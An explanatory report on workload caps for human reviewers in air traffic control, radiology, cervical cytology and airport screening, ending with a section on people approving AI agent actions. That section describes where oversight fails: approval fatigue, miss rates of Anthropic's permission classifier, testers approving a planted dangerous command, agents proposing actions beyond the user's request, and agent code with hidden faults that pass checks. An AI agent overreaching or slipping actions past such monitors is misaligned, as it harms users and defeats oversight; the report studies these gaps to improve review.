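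When a sector is too busy, a supervisor can split it between two controllers. In a control tower, one person may do several jobs in quiet periods and hand some over when traffic builds up. The FAA's current rules allow a tower to combine other duties with local control, the job of handling take-offs and landings, only when traffic is much lighter than usual. But splitting the work requires another qualified controller, and the two then have to coordinate.

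### Keeping aircraft on the ground

If splitting a sector isn't enough, traffic managers can delay aircraft before they reach it. This is called flow management, and the intergovernmental organisation EUROCONTROL coordinates it in Europe. EUROCONTROL (2026) reports significant delays at control centres in Seville and Madrid in December 2025 because demand exceeded sector capacity.

Flow management caps the number of flights entering a sector. The extra flights wait at the gate, where they can't cause a midair collision, and each one still gets a controller's attention when it enters the sector. Unread scans are harder to hold back safely, because a patient may get worse while waiting.

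Intake caps can become expensive quickly, as a simplified example shows. Suppose that 50 flights are due to enter a sector in one hour and 30 in each hour after that, and that the sector can accept 40 an hour. After the first hour, 10 flights are waiting. The sector works through this backlog over the second hour. If the queue grows and shrinks steadily, the total delay is the area under a triangle two hours long and 10 flights high:

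½ × 2 hours × 10 flights = 10 flight-hours, or 600 minutes.

Now suppose managers cut the limit by 5 percent, to 38 flights an hour. The backlog reaches 12 and falls by only 8 an hour, so it takes another hour and a half to clear. The total delay becomes ½ × 2.5 × 12 = 15 flight-hours, or 900 minutes, which is 50 percent more than under the original limit. If demand stayed above the limit all day, the queue would keep growing until airlines cancelled flights.

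### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. The NTSB found that controllers' workload contributed to the collision, even though the airport had several ways to limit it.

The tower could assign one controller to local control and another to helicopters, but one person was doing both jobs that night. Local rules set hours when the two positions should normally be separate, but let the supervisor combine them at any time. Since June 2024, no one had been required to record the reason for combining them, and the investigators could not determine why the positions had been combined earlier that day.

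In Homendy's account, the controller handled between 7 and 12 aircraft during the last 20 minutes before the collision. The controller felt "a little overwhelmed" about 10 to 15 minutes before the collision, when there were about ten aircraft, and considered asking for a second controller. Then a helicopter left, and the traffic seemed manageable again. About 90 seconds before the collision, the number of aircraft rose to 12. There were 29 radio transmissions in the last two minutes, or about one every four seconds.

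If the positions had been separate, one controller would have had 7 airplanes at that point and the other 5 helicopters. The NTSB concluded that the combined workload harmed the controller's performance and awareness of the traffic, and that the positions should have been separate. The tower was below its staffing target, but enough controllers were present that evening to fill both positions.

The decision was the supervisor's, who told investigators that there had been no need to split the positions because there was only one helicopter at a time, but there had been five at the earlier peak. The supervisor had been working for over four hours, including more than two in the supervisory role. The NTSB concluded that this long stretch of work and complacency had probably made the supervisor less alert. The two-hour limit in the union contract does not cover supervisors, and the NTSB recommended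 that the FAA create limits for them.

The conclusion about alertness is an inference, because nobody measured alertness that night. The investigators thought the supervisor probably was not short of sleep. They relied partly on a 1989 simulation in which, after more than 90 minutes, people took longer to notice complex problems, such as two aircraft on the same path at the same height. The simulation is reasonable supporting evidence, but supervising a tower is a different task.

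The tower also lacked a formal way to assess risk as conditions changed. Supervisors had a list of factors to consider, including staffing, weather and traffic, but no guidance on how to weigh them. Controllers had no guidance on when to ask for help. Limiting workload therefore depended on a busy controller admitting to being overloaded, or on a supervisor, who may not have been alert, noticing the problem. The NTSB recommended a risk assessment tool for supervisors. A fixed trigger, such as splitting the positions whenever one person had ten aircraft, would have been cruder but would not have relied on the controller's or supervisor's judgement.

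The airport's cap on flights, like a daily limit on scans, did not prevent rushes within the period it covered. Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* explains that the cap applied to two-hour blocks, and that airlines clustered their arrivals at the beginning and end of each block. The NTSB has therefore recommended limits for every 30 minutes instead. In May 2023, staff at the facility that handled approaching aircraft had proposed reducing the arrival rate, but the proposal did not reach the right managers.

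That facility also left less space between arriving aircraft than the tower had asked for. Controllers sent some arrivals to runway 33 to relieve the main runway. The jet was making that approach when it collided with the helicopter, so the crowded arrivals affected the jet's route as well as the controller's workload.

Workload was only one of the causes. The first cause listed in NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* is the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach. The report also lists the FAA's failure to review the route and the air traffic system's excessive reliance on visual separation, in which pilots look for other aircraft and avoid them. The helicopter crew said twice that they could see the jet. They were flying above the maximum height for the route, partly because the Army had not made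 sure pilots understood the possible errors in their altimeters.

The helicopter crew also did not hear the word "circling" in the controller's description of the jet's approach, and a brief transmission from the helicopter blocked most of a later instruction to pass behind the jet. A conflict alert sounded in the tower, but the controller did not issue the standard safety alert, which might have prompted either crew to turn away. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wilson, 2026) notes that conflict alerts were common in that tower and that controllers may have become used to them.

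The collision therefore doesn't isolate the effect of staffing or workload limits. The NTSB concluded only that the helicopter "might have" received a better warning if two controllers had shared the work. Some controllers at the tower thought that combining the positions reduced their workload, because they didn't have to coordinate with a colleague. One accident also can't show how much riskier the combined position was without figures for the hours the tower spent in each arrangement.

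### Do staff shortages make flying less safe?

The Washington tower had enough people that evening, but many American facilities are short of controllers. In a report requested by Congress, the National Academies found that 19 of the largest facilities were at least 15 percent below their staffing targets. Those facilities handled 27 percent of commercial flights but had 40 percent of all delays. Shortages may explain some of that difference, though big, crowded airports would probably have more delays anyway.

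According to the report, the effects of staffing levels on fatigue and safety "remain unproven empirically". In the airspace between airports, controllers had 8.6 losses of separation per million operations in fiscal year 2023, down from an average of 10.3 in 2017–2019. The lower rate doesn't suggest that safety was getting worse, but the committee would not draw conclusions about controllers from it without more complete data.

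The committee recommended using the FAA's confidential records of close calls to check the agency's staffing targets, for example by comparing facilities that meet their targets with those that fall short. In 2014, an earlier committee had called for research on staffing and safety, but the FAA kept its data and analysis in-house, and no external studies followed.

Even a good comparison might find no difference in safety, either because staffing has little effect on errors or because managers at short-staffed facilities slow traffic until the remaining controllers can handle it. In the second case, intake caps would be working, and the shortage would appear as delays.

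Controllers' overtime rose from 2 percent of hours worked in 2010 to 9 percent in 2024. Over the same period, the number of controllers fell by 13 percent while traffic grew by 4 percent. Overtime also grew at well-staffed facilities, reaching 6 or 7 percent at those more than 15 percent above their staffing targets, so a shortage of controllers doesn't seem to explain all of the increase.

Inefficient schedules may explain part of this. The control tower in Columbus, Ohio, scheduled 27 controllers on Mondays when the FAA's software recommended 18. Employees complained of mandatory six-day weeks with "nothing to do" on their overtime days. A limit on hours would still have protected those controllers' rest, but better scheduling could have done so without hiring anyone.

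The controllers' union, NATCA, blames the shortage on the staffing model that the committee favoured (*National Academies of Sciences Report Doubles Down on Failed Controller Staffing Model*, 2025). The committee responds mainly that the FAA hired only about two-thirds of the controllers that this model called for between 2013 and 2023. But the committee also admits that it could not test whether the model's targets are accurate, so neither side has shown how many controllers are enough.

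### The cost of delay

Flow management delayed flights in Europe by an average of 2.4 minutes in 2025, according to EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Overview* (2026). Limits in the airspace between airports accounted for 1.7 minutes of this, and limits at airports for 0.7. Across 11.1 million flights, the delays added up to about 27 million minutes. The average delay was 17 percent lower than in 2024, but the part from the airspace between airports was still well above the EU's target of 0.9 minutes, cited in EUROCONTROL's *Special #FlashBriefing* (2025).

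Some of this delay comes from bad weather and strikes. EUROCONTROL's *Monthly Briefing July 2025* (2025) separates the causes for one of the busiest months:

| Cause of delay, July 2025 | Minutes per flight |
|---|---|
| Weather | 1.8 |
| Lack of capacity | 1.7 |
| Lack of staff | 0.5 |
| All causes | 4.9 |

Capacity and staffing together accounted for 2.2 minutes of delay per flight, or about 2.4 million minutes in the month. The two are hard to separate completely because a centre with more controllers can often open more sectors.

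AVweb's *European Air Traffic Delays Rise, Cost Billions* reports figures from IATA, the airlines' trade association, showing that delays between 2015 and October 2025 totalled 111.5 million minutes and cost €16.1 billion. That is about €144 a minute, of which airlines bore about €87 and the rest was the value of passengers' lost time. At this average rate, the capacity and staffing delays of July 2025 cost about €350 million, including €210 million for airlines.

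Airlines have an interest in high estimates, but EUROCONTROL's figures point to a similar cost. EUROCONTROL's *Performance Review Report 2024* puts the cost to airspace users that year at about €2.8 billion. That is a little over €90 for each of the year's roughly 30 million minutes of delay, or about €120 if the estimate covers only delays between airports.

Managing Europe's existing controllers and sectors better can reduce these costs without raising the traffic limits. CANSO's *Summer 2025* reports that delays due to capacity and staffing each fell by 25 percent between the summers of 2024 and 2025, although traffic grew by 3 percent. CANSO, which represents air traffic control providers, credits their better rostering and decisions about when to open sectors. Hiring more controllers takes longer. In the United States, new recruits take an average of at least 4.8 years to qualify fully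 at an en route centre.

Delay minutes don't include cancelled flights. In 2025 the FAA limited flights at Newark, and in November it ordered airlines to cut flights at major airports because it was short of controllers. A passenger whose flight is cancelled may lose a day, but the flight adds nothing to the average delay. A cap that forces cancellations can therefore seem less disruptive than one that makes everyone wait.

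## Have explicit caps been shown to raise catch rates?

Air traffic control accepts costly delays to limit workload, but the FAA evaluated few of its attempts to reduce errors, so its records can't show how much the limits help. Researchers have come closer to testing workload caps in medicine and airport security.

### What would count as proof

A convincing test would compare similar reviewers doing the same work with and without a cap. It should randomly assign reviewers to work under the cap, or randomize which departments adopt it first. Otherwise, the departments that adopt it may be the ones that were already improving or the ones that had the most serious problems.

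The researchers would also need to count missed problems independently of the reviewers. Airports can insert images of fake weapons among the real bags, so they know how many there are to find. Screening programmes can follow patients for years to see who turns out to have cancer, and hospitals can have a second doctor re-read every scan. Counting only the errors that come to light is risky, because a cap can also change how many are discovered. Radiologists with more time might check more of their colleagues' old reports, and the hospital would then record more errors even if its radiologists made fewer. The researchers would also need to count false alarms and the problems in the overflow.

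A trial like this would be large but feasible. The California hospital recorded 2.58 errors per 1,000 examinations on busier shifts and 1.59 on quieter ones. A trial that found errors in the same way would need about 33,000 examinations in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. Together, the two groups would take roughly 20 months of the hospital's work. If second readers rechecked every scan and found important errors in 4.5 percent of them, as in the Nottingham neuroradiology scans, about 1,800 examinations in each group would be enough to detect the same proportional drop. Both figures are rough, and a real trial would need more examinations because some radiologists make more errors than others.

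### Recommended limits in radiology

Ivanovic and colleagues cite two national recommendations on reading speed. In 2012 Britain's Royal College of Radiologists (RCR) advised radiologists to interpret up to six CT or MRI examinations an hour, or up to two if they were complex. In 2022 the Japanese College of Radiology recommended up to four examinations an hour.

Over a nine-hour shift, the British figure would allow 54 examinations and the Japanese figure 36. Ivanovic and colleagues recommend 19 to 26 a shift, and they cite a survey in which 42 heads of academic neuroradiology divisions put the ideal at 25 to 33. The experts disagree so widely that probably no one has found a point where accuracy starts to drop.

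The British figure no longer stands. The college withdrew the 2012 document and replaced it with RCR's *Radiology reporting figures for service planning 2022* (2022), which gives the number of reports to expect on average from a four-hour session:

| Examination | Reports per session | Reports per hour |
|---|---|---|
| CT, one body part | 16 | 4 |
| CT, four body parts | 6 | 1.5 |
| MRI, one body part | 14 | 3.5 |
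| MRI, three body parts | 8 | 2 |
| X-ray | 80 | 20 |

The CT and MRI figures come mainly from the reporting times of 187 radiologists at seven hospital trusts. The RCR added some time for looking at images before starting the report and for loading the next case. The resulting averages describe what large departments achieve and are meant to help managers decide how many people to hire. The RCR tells managers not to treat them as a minimum or maximum for any individual, partly because individual speeds vary widely and are "poorly related to reporting accuracy".

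No published study seems to have compared error rates before and after either college's recommendation. RCR acknowledges that there is little evidence about accuracy in different working conditions. It also cites a 2018 study in which radiologists made more discrepancies in sessions with fewer than 24 reports, the opposite of the pattern in California. Quiet sessions may contain harder cases, so the study doesn't show that a light load causes mistakes, but it doesn't support a cap either.

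In *Guidelines and recommendations for radiologist staffing, education and training*, Brady, Loewe and colleagues (2025) found no usable staffing guideline across the 27 EU countries. They report no agreed definition of how much one radiologist should read. They consider the number of reports a poor measure of workload because an X-ray can take less than a minute to read and a complex MRI up to an hour. Instead, they propose planning staff around the hours that each scanner or service operates.

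The American College of Radiology (ACR) had no official guideline on the subject when Ivanovic and colleagues published their study in 2024, and it doesn't appear to have adopted one since. It lists 326 policies, including resolutions from 2025, but none has a title about reading volume or shift length. The closest is a 2019 policy on burnout. ACR's council approved standards for using AI in imaging at its 2026 annual meeting. ACR's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI*, which describes that decision, does not mention a workload limit.

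### The argument over mandatory limits

Frank Lexa, a radiologist with a senior post at the college's leadership institute, called for national limits in 2021. Health Imaging's *‘Time has come’ to impose radiology workload, duty limits* reports that he proposed a maximum shift of ten hours and an hourly limit that varied by type of case, to protect radiologists' health and careers as well as their performance. Radiology Business' *5 reasons the time is not right for mandating limits* quotes his argument that the aviation industry had taken similar steps, which were difficult but right for safety. He also wanted the limits to have a scientific basis.

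Robert Alexander, Stephen Waite and colleagues argued in *Mandating Limits on Workload, Duty, and Speed in Radiology* (2022) that there is no basis yet for setting a specific cap. They accept that very heavy workloads must harm accuracy at some point, but say nobody knows where that point is, so any number would be arbitrary and no better than letting radiologists regulate themselves.

One reason is that cases differ. Experts can spot an obvious cancer on a chest X-ray in a quarter of a second, but they sometimes miss a subtle one however long they look. In some experiments, radiologists did about as well with four seconds as with unlimited time. Radiologists differ too. In the study of fellows' night work, error rates rose at night overall, but 10 of the 32 fellows made fewer errors at night than during the day.

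Alexander and colleagues also doubt that slowing people down makes them more careful. Forcing people to respond more slowly in a search for rare targets did not noticeably change their error rate. Extra time may even lead radiologists to second-guess correct findings, and in one study, the findings residents reported late in their search of an image were more often wrong than right. This is a serious problem for throughput caps, which give reviewers more time but can't make them use it well. The experiment in which radiologists missed more at double speed still matters, because removing pressure from someone who is rushing is different from slowing someone who has finished looking.

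Limits could also create a backlog of unread scans. If radiologists must read every scan that arrives, an hourly limit makes the working day longer, so it conflicts with a limit on shift length unless the hospital hires more people.

Alexander and colleagues' best example of an arbitrary rule is the limit on resident doctors' working hours. New York limited residents to 80 hours a week in 1989, and the national body that accredits their training adopted limits on duty hours in 2003. Bertrand Bell, who led the commission behind the New York rule, later wrote that the 80-hour figure came from informal reasoning "on my porch". Residents slept better and were less tired, but a meta-analysis found no consistent improvement in patient safety. Shorter hours mean that more doctors look after each patient, which may have offset the benefit of rest. Patient safety depends on much more than catching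 problems, so the result is only indirect evidence about reviewers.

No trial supports self-regulation either, and people don't choose their pace for accuracy alone. In the data behind the British planning figures, radiologists took an average of 15 minutes to report a CT scan of one body part during normal hours, but 7 minutes when they volunteered for extra work paid by the report. The volunteers may have been faster readers, and the extra work was non-urgent scans, so the fee may not explain the whole gap. Even so, there is no reason to assume that the pace people choose when paid by the report is the best one for patients.

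The error rate may rise steadily with speed, with no particular speed separating safe from unsafe. In that case, even an arbitrary limit would reduce errors per scan if it slowed people down. Research on accuracy can help in choosing the limit, but someone would also have to decide how long a delay is worth accepting to avoid one error.

Both sides want limits to rest on evidence. Lexa thinks the risk of overwork justifies starting now. Alexander and colleagues accept that regulation may eventually be necessary, but they think a badly chosen rule could do more harm than having none.

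### The American limit on cervical slides

American law caps the throughput of cytotechnologists, who examine cervical smears (Pap tests) under a microscope for abnormal cells. Like radiologists in breast screening, they look for rare abnormalities.

The limit of 100 slides a day followed a scandal. In November 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that cheap laboratories gave examiners an incentive to rush, according to *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010). Congress passed a new law on laboratory standards in 1988, and the limit became a central part of the new rules.

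The rule, as quoted in Roberson's (2012) comment to a federal advisory committee, bars anyone from examining more than 100 slides in 24 hours and bars laboratories from using that figure as a performance target. Each laboratory must also set a personal limit for every examiner, based on that person's performance, and reassess it at least every six months. The daily maximum assumes eight hours of work, and *Informatics applied to cytology* gives the corresponding hourly limit as 12.5 slides, or 4.8 minutes per slide. The hourly limit prevents an examiner from doing all 100 slides in a morning, which a daily cap alone would allow.

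The best evidence on slide load concerns speed. *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes* describes research by Elsheikh and colleagues in which examiners' average time fell from 5 to 3.7 minutes a slide. As it fell, the share of slides with abnormal findings dropped from 10.4 to 8.3 percent, and the false negative rate rose from 3.8 to 7.0 percent. The slower pace was just within the legal limit for manual work, and the faster one was about 30 percent above it.

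The change in the false negative rate doesn't match the change in abnormal findings. If the false negative rate is the share of abnormal slides that examiners missed, the catch rate fell from 96.2 to 93.0 percent. That alone would have lowered abnormal findings only from 10.4 to about 10.1 percent. The rest of the drop could reflect fewer false alarms, a different mix of slides, or abnormalities that both the examiners and the quality check missed. The results are a good reason to worry about haste, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

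As in the double-speed experiment, examiners who slowed down would find more problems only with extra staff. In eight hours, an examiner could read 96 slides at the slower pace and report about 10 as abnormal, or read 130 at the faster pace and report about 11. If a colleague read the other 34 slides at the slower pace, the two would report between 13 and 14. These figures are illustrative, and some of the slides reported as abnormal would be false alarms.

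Computer imaging has made the legal limit harder to apply, because it picks out the parts of a slide that most need attention and leaves examiners less to look at. Regulators raised the limit to 200 slides a day for laboratories using one such system. Over eight hours, that allows 2.4 minutes a slide, well below the 3.7 minutes at which Elsheikh and colleagues found more misses. The comparison isn't exact, because the time examiners need depends on how much of the slide they examine. But when a machine makes each item quicker to review, the cap can rise before anyone has shown that people remain as accurate.

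Roberson points out that the limit of 100 predates automated screening, and asks for rules that can adapt to new technology. In August 2026 New York was revising its own daily limit for cervical slides. The marked-up text of *Pathology Proposed Revisions* (2026), from the Wadsworth Center, the state's public health laboratory, includes both 80 and 100.

After more than three decades, there seems to be no controlled comparison of what examiners missed with and without the legal limit. A simple comparison of the years before and after the 1988 law would not isolate the limit's effect, because the law also changed many other laboratory practices.

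### Compulsory breaks at airports

The closest thing to a direct test of a cap comes from airport security, where baggage screeners must take a break every 20 to 30 minutes.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study that compared two groups of screeners at work. One group kept to the usual 20-minute sessions. The other could continue for up to 60 minutes or take a break sooner. The researchers found no difference in how many simulated threats the two groups detected among the real bags.

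This study comes close to the standard for proof because the screeners did the same job in a real workplace, only one group had a strict limit, and the researchers knew how many threats there were to find. The result suggests that a compulsory break adds little when people can take one whenever they need it. It doesn't show that people can safely work for an hour without stopping, because screeners in the group without the strict limit could choose to rest.

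The study could have missed a small benefit, depending on how many threats it used. If each group saw 500 threats and caught about 80 percent of them, the study could easily miss a true difference of 5 percentage points. Averaging over the whole session could also hide a late decline. If detection held at 80 percent for 40 minutes and then dropped to 74 percent, the average for the hour would fall by only 2 points.

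A study of 16 radar operators, which mixed simulated data with live air traffic, also found no decline over time, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

In one undercover operation, screeners missed more than 70 percent of mock knives, guns and explosives. Fatigue after 20 minutes is unlikely to explain so many misses, so better training or equipment may help more than shorter sessions.

Radiology has no equally direct test. The department that shortened its residents' night shifts had no control group, and the CO-OPS trial in English breast screening changed the order of the cases but not how long readers worked.

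### What would a radiology cap cost?

If the link between shift volume and errors in Ivanovic and colleagues' data were entirely causal, moving 1,000 examinations from busier shifts to quieter ones would prevent about one detected error. This estimate is illustrative and doesn't show that a cap would have that effect.

Health Imaging reports that shifts with an error averaged about 46 examinations in the group's earlier study. Cutting shifts of that size to 26 would require

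1,000/26 − 1,000/46 = 38.5 − 21.7 ≈ 17 extra shifts

for every 1,000 examinations. The hospital would therefore need about 17 more shifts to prevent one detected error.

A shift of 46 examinations is busier than most, so this overstates the extra staffing the hospital as a whole would need. Going from 34 examinations per shift, the average for error-free shifts, to 26 would take about 9 extra shifts for every 1,000 examinations and lower the overall error rate from 2.36 to 1.59 per 1,000. That is 12 extra shifts for each detected error avoided. Even this may be optimistic, because the lower rate comes from shifts with 11 to 26 examinations and might be a little higher if everyone read exactly 26.

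Counting undetected errors could make the cap look much more effective. The hospital may have found only one in 8 to one in 25 of its errors. If the cap reduced undetected errors by the same proportion as detected ones, 17 extra shifts would prevent between 8 and 25 errors, or roughly one error for every one or two extra shifts. But if the hospital detected a larger share of the errors made on busy shifts, the cap might prevent few errors or none.

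Avoiding lawsuits could offset some of the cost. Ivanovic and colleagues cite a median settlement of $1.95 million from an analysis of neuroradiology malpractice claims. If an extra shift cost $2,500, 17 of them would cost $42,500. The cap would pay for itself if about one in 46 of the detected errors it prevented would otherwise have led to a settlement of that size. The $2,500 is an assumption, and most errors never lead to a claim.

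If a hospital had the money for extra shifts but could find nobody to hire, cutting its workload from 46 examinations a shift to 26 would leave 435 of every 1,000 unread. It would avoid roughly 0.5 detected errors among the 565 it did read, while the other patients waited for a diagnosis. American patients already wait longer than they used to. Imaging Technology News' *Study Reveals Imaging Interpretation Turnaround Time Continues to Rise* (2026) describes an analysis of 2.9 million outpatient examinations, in which the time from scan to interpretation rose by 27 percent between 2023 and 2024.

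Training a radiologist takes at least five years. In the 17 EU countries that supplied age data, Brady and colleagues expect about 19 percent of radiologists to retire within five years. A strict cap introduced quickly would therefore lengthen waits or add work for other staff before it reduced workloads for everyone.

### How strong is the evidence?

The grades below are for the evidence that a cap raises the catch rate. "Strong" would mean that several controlled comparisons agreed, and "moderate" would mean that there was at least one good controlled comparison. "Weak" means that the evidence is indirect, uncontrolled or too imprecise.

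| Type of cap | Closest test of the cap itself | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput cap | None | Weak |
| Time-on-task cap: compulsory breaks | Airport comparison, which found no difference | Weak, and mostly against a benefit |
| Time-on-task cap: shorter night shifts | Hospital change from 12 hours to 10, with fewer errors afterwards | Weak, but in favour of a benefit |

Nobody has shown that a throughput cap makes people read more carefully. The double-speed experiment and the slide research both suggest that people miss more when they hurry, and the hospital records mostly support this. But people given fewer cases might finish early, spend the extra time on phone calls or become more willing to flag harmless cases. The evidence justifies a trial, and perhaps a limit on the most extreme workloads, but not a particular number.

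Researchers have tested time-on-task caps more directly, and the results depend on the kind of limit. Compulsory breaks have little support for people who control their own pace and can rest when they choose, but may still help people who lack that control, like the participants in Mackworth's experiment. Shorter night shifts have better support, because the drop in errors after the hospital's change fits the rise in errors found in the last two hours of a 12-hour shift.

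Neither kind of cap has been tested in a trial that also counted problems in the work beyond the cap. The residents' department came closest, since senior radiologists checked the residents' reports before and after the change. But its discrepancy rate covered only those reports, so it doesn't measure how well other people did the work during the hours the residents gave up.

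## How well do people review the actions of AI agents?

No one seems to have tested a workload cap on people who approve the actions of AI agents. But researchers have begun to measure how many harmful actions approvers let through. In the largest study, people let most of them through, even early in a session.

### What an approver sees

When an agent reaches an action that its settings do not already permit, the program pauses the agent and shows the user an approval prompt. The user can allow the action once, refuse it, or allow all similar actions from then on. After a refusal, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task, which may lead to another prompt.

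Most approval prompts give the user little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the usual prompt shows a raw command on a single line. Even a short command can do almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The same paper examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt did not make the command's effect clear (a few reports involved both).

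Many users in effect cap their own workload by choosing to see fewer approval prompts, which lets other actions run unchecked. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of Claude Code users have at some point turned off the prompts or told the program to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and 3 said they read prompts carefully.

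The person who gave an agent its task may approve its actions, or a company may have staff reviewers do this for many people's agents. Users know what they asked for, but each approval request interrupts their work and each refusal delays it. Staff reviewers can give reviewing their full attention, but they have to work out what each user wanted.

Caps suit staff reviewers better because an employer can schedule their hours and divide the queue among them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that use agents, recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer over a given period. If the load exceeds that maximum, it recommends slowing the system down, pausing less important agents or adding reviewers. However, most research so far concerns people supervising a single agent.

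### What does a 93 percent approval rate mean?

When Anthropic described its automatic check for Claude Code, it reported that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts. Its more recent figure is 97 percent. The company describes "approval fatigue," in which people who have approved many prompts stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

The approval rate alone cannot show how many harmful actions people miss. Suppose agents make 1,000 requests, of which 50 are harmful. A perfect reviewer would stop those 50 and approve the other 950, or 95 percent. A reviewer who refused 50 requests at random would also approve 95 percent, but would stop only two or three of the harmful ones. To tell these reviewers apart, someone has to know which requests were harmful.

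Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. The difference fits Anthropic's account of fatigue, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with, such as the design of a new feature. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to get work done rather than growing trust in the agent.

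### Anthropic's automatic check

The automatic check is a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe. It works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at greater length about whatever the first stage flagged. The company tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 from real use) | Unauthorised actions missed (52 from real use) | Artificial data leaks missed (1,000) |
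|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17 percent figure is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Those actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. The classifier may do worse on them.

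Anthropic accepts that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. People also still handle some of the harder cases, because Claude Code goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

### A dangerous command in an ordinary session

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Approving the command had no effect.

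Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent), including all but 6 that the testers refused.

Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This is the closest anyone has come to measuring how volume affects approvers, but it does not show that the earlier prompts caused the decline. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. Someone who approves everything without reading gets through prompts quickly, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the least careful from the start. Anthropic also does not give false alarm rates for different points in the session, so it is unclear whether testers became more reluctant to refuse or just stopped reading.

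Even if the earlier prompts caused all of the decline, a cap could prevent only a small share of the misses. If every tester had refused at the early rate of 17 percent, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, and would still have approved about 874.

The testers may have been less careful than people at work, because they had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its classifier does better. But the company's records of real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

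### Do people do better with more information?

People catch far more unsafe actions when the approval prompt gives them more information. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 proposed actions each, half of them unsafe. In one example, an agent asks to send a report to an approved recipient. The request looks harmless, but the report contains data the user had said must not be shared.

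Each volunteer saw one of four displays. The fourth gave the same facts as the third, but linked the earlier steps to a statement of what the action would do. The d′ column shows how well people told unsafe requests from safe ones, and the c column shows how reluctant they were to refuse. Both are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Display | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c | Median time |
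|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33.2 seconds |

People who had more information were better at spotting unsafe requests and more willing to refuse. The gain from organising the same facts differently could be due to chance, because only 20 people used each display. The best display took twice as long to use as the simplest one, so a reviewer who switched from the simplest to the best would review about half as many requests an hour.

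A clearer display does not always make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new way of presenting the work of an agent that answers questions by browsing the web. With the new display, the 12 participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

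### Do people do better with fewer prompts?

An experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gave some people fewer prompts than others. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

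People who had to approve all 18 actions blocked 59.6 percent of the seven that overreached. In a second group, an automated check allowed eight of the routine actions, so people saw ten prompts, including all seven overreaching ones. They blocked 53.9 percent. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign here that fewer prompts helped. The second group spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 in the first, perhaps because a larger share of their prompts needed thought.

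A third group wrote their own rules in advance and saw about 11 prompts. The share of overreaching actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the first group. The three designs differed in several ways, so the result does not show that fewer prompts make people careless. Eighteen prompts is also a light load, and cutting it to ten is very different from cutting 500 to 50.

The blocking rates may understate how often people caught overreaching actions, because some of those actions were harmless and people may have chosen to allow them. In the first group, 88 percent let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. The group blocked 68 percent of the other overreaching actions.

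### Faults in code written by agents

Programmers who work with agents also have to check the finished code. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers six tasks each to do with a coding agent. The agent's code had a fault that passed the automatic checks in two of the tasks, and a fault that made the checks fail in another two. Participants readily noticed the faults that the checks revealed, but they found and fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden ones (39 percent).

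Beginners resolved 17 percent of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. Only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, so these rates are rough. Confidence was a poor guide to success, since participants rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a fault.

The catch rate rose from 28 percent in the first three tasks to 51 percent in the last three, whereas a vigilance decrement would have lowered it. Participants saw their results after the third task, which may have made them more careful. Practice could also explain the improvement.

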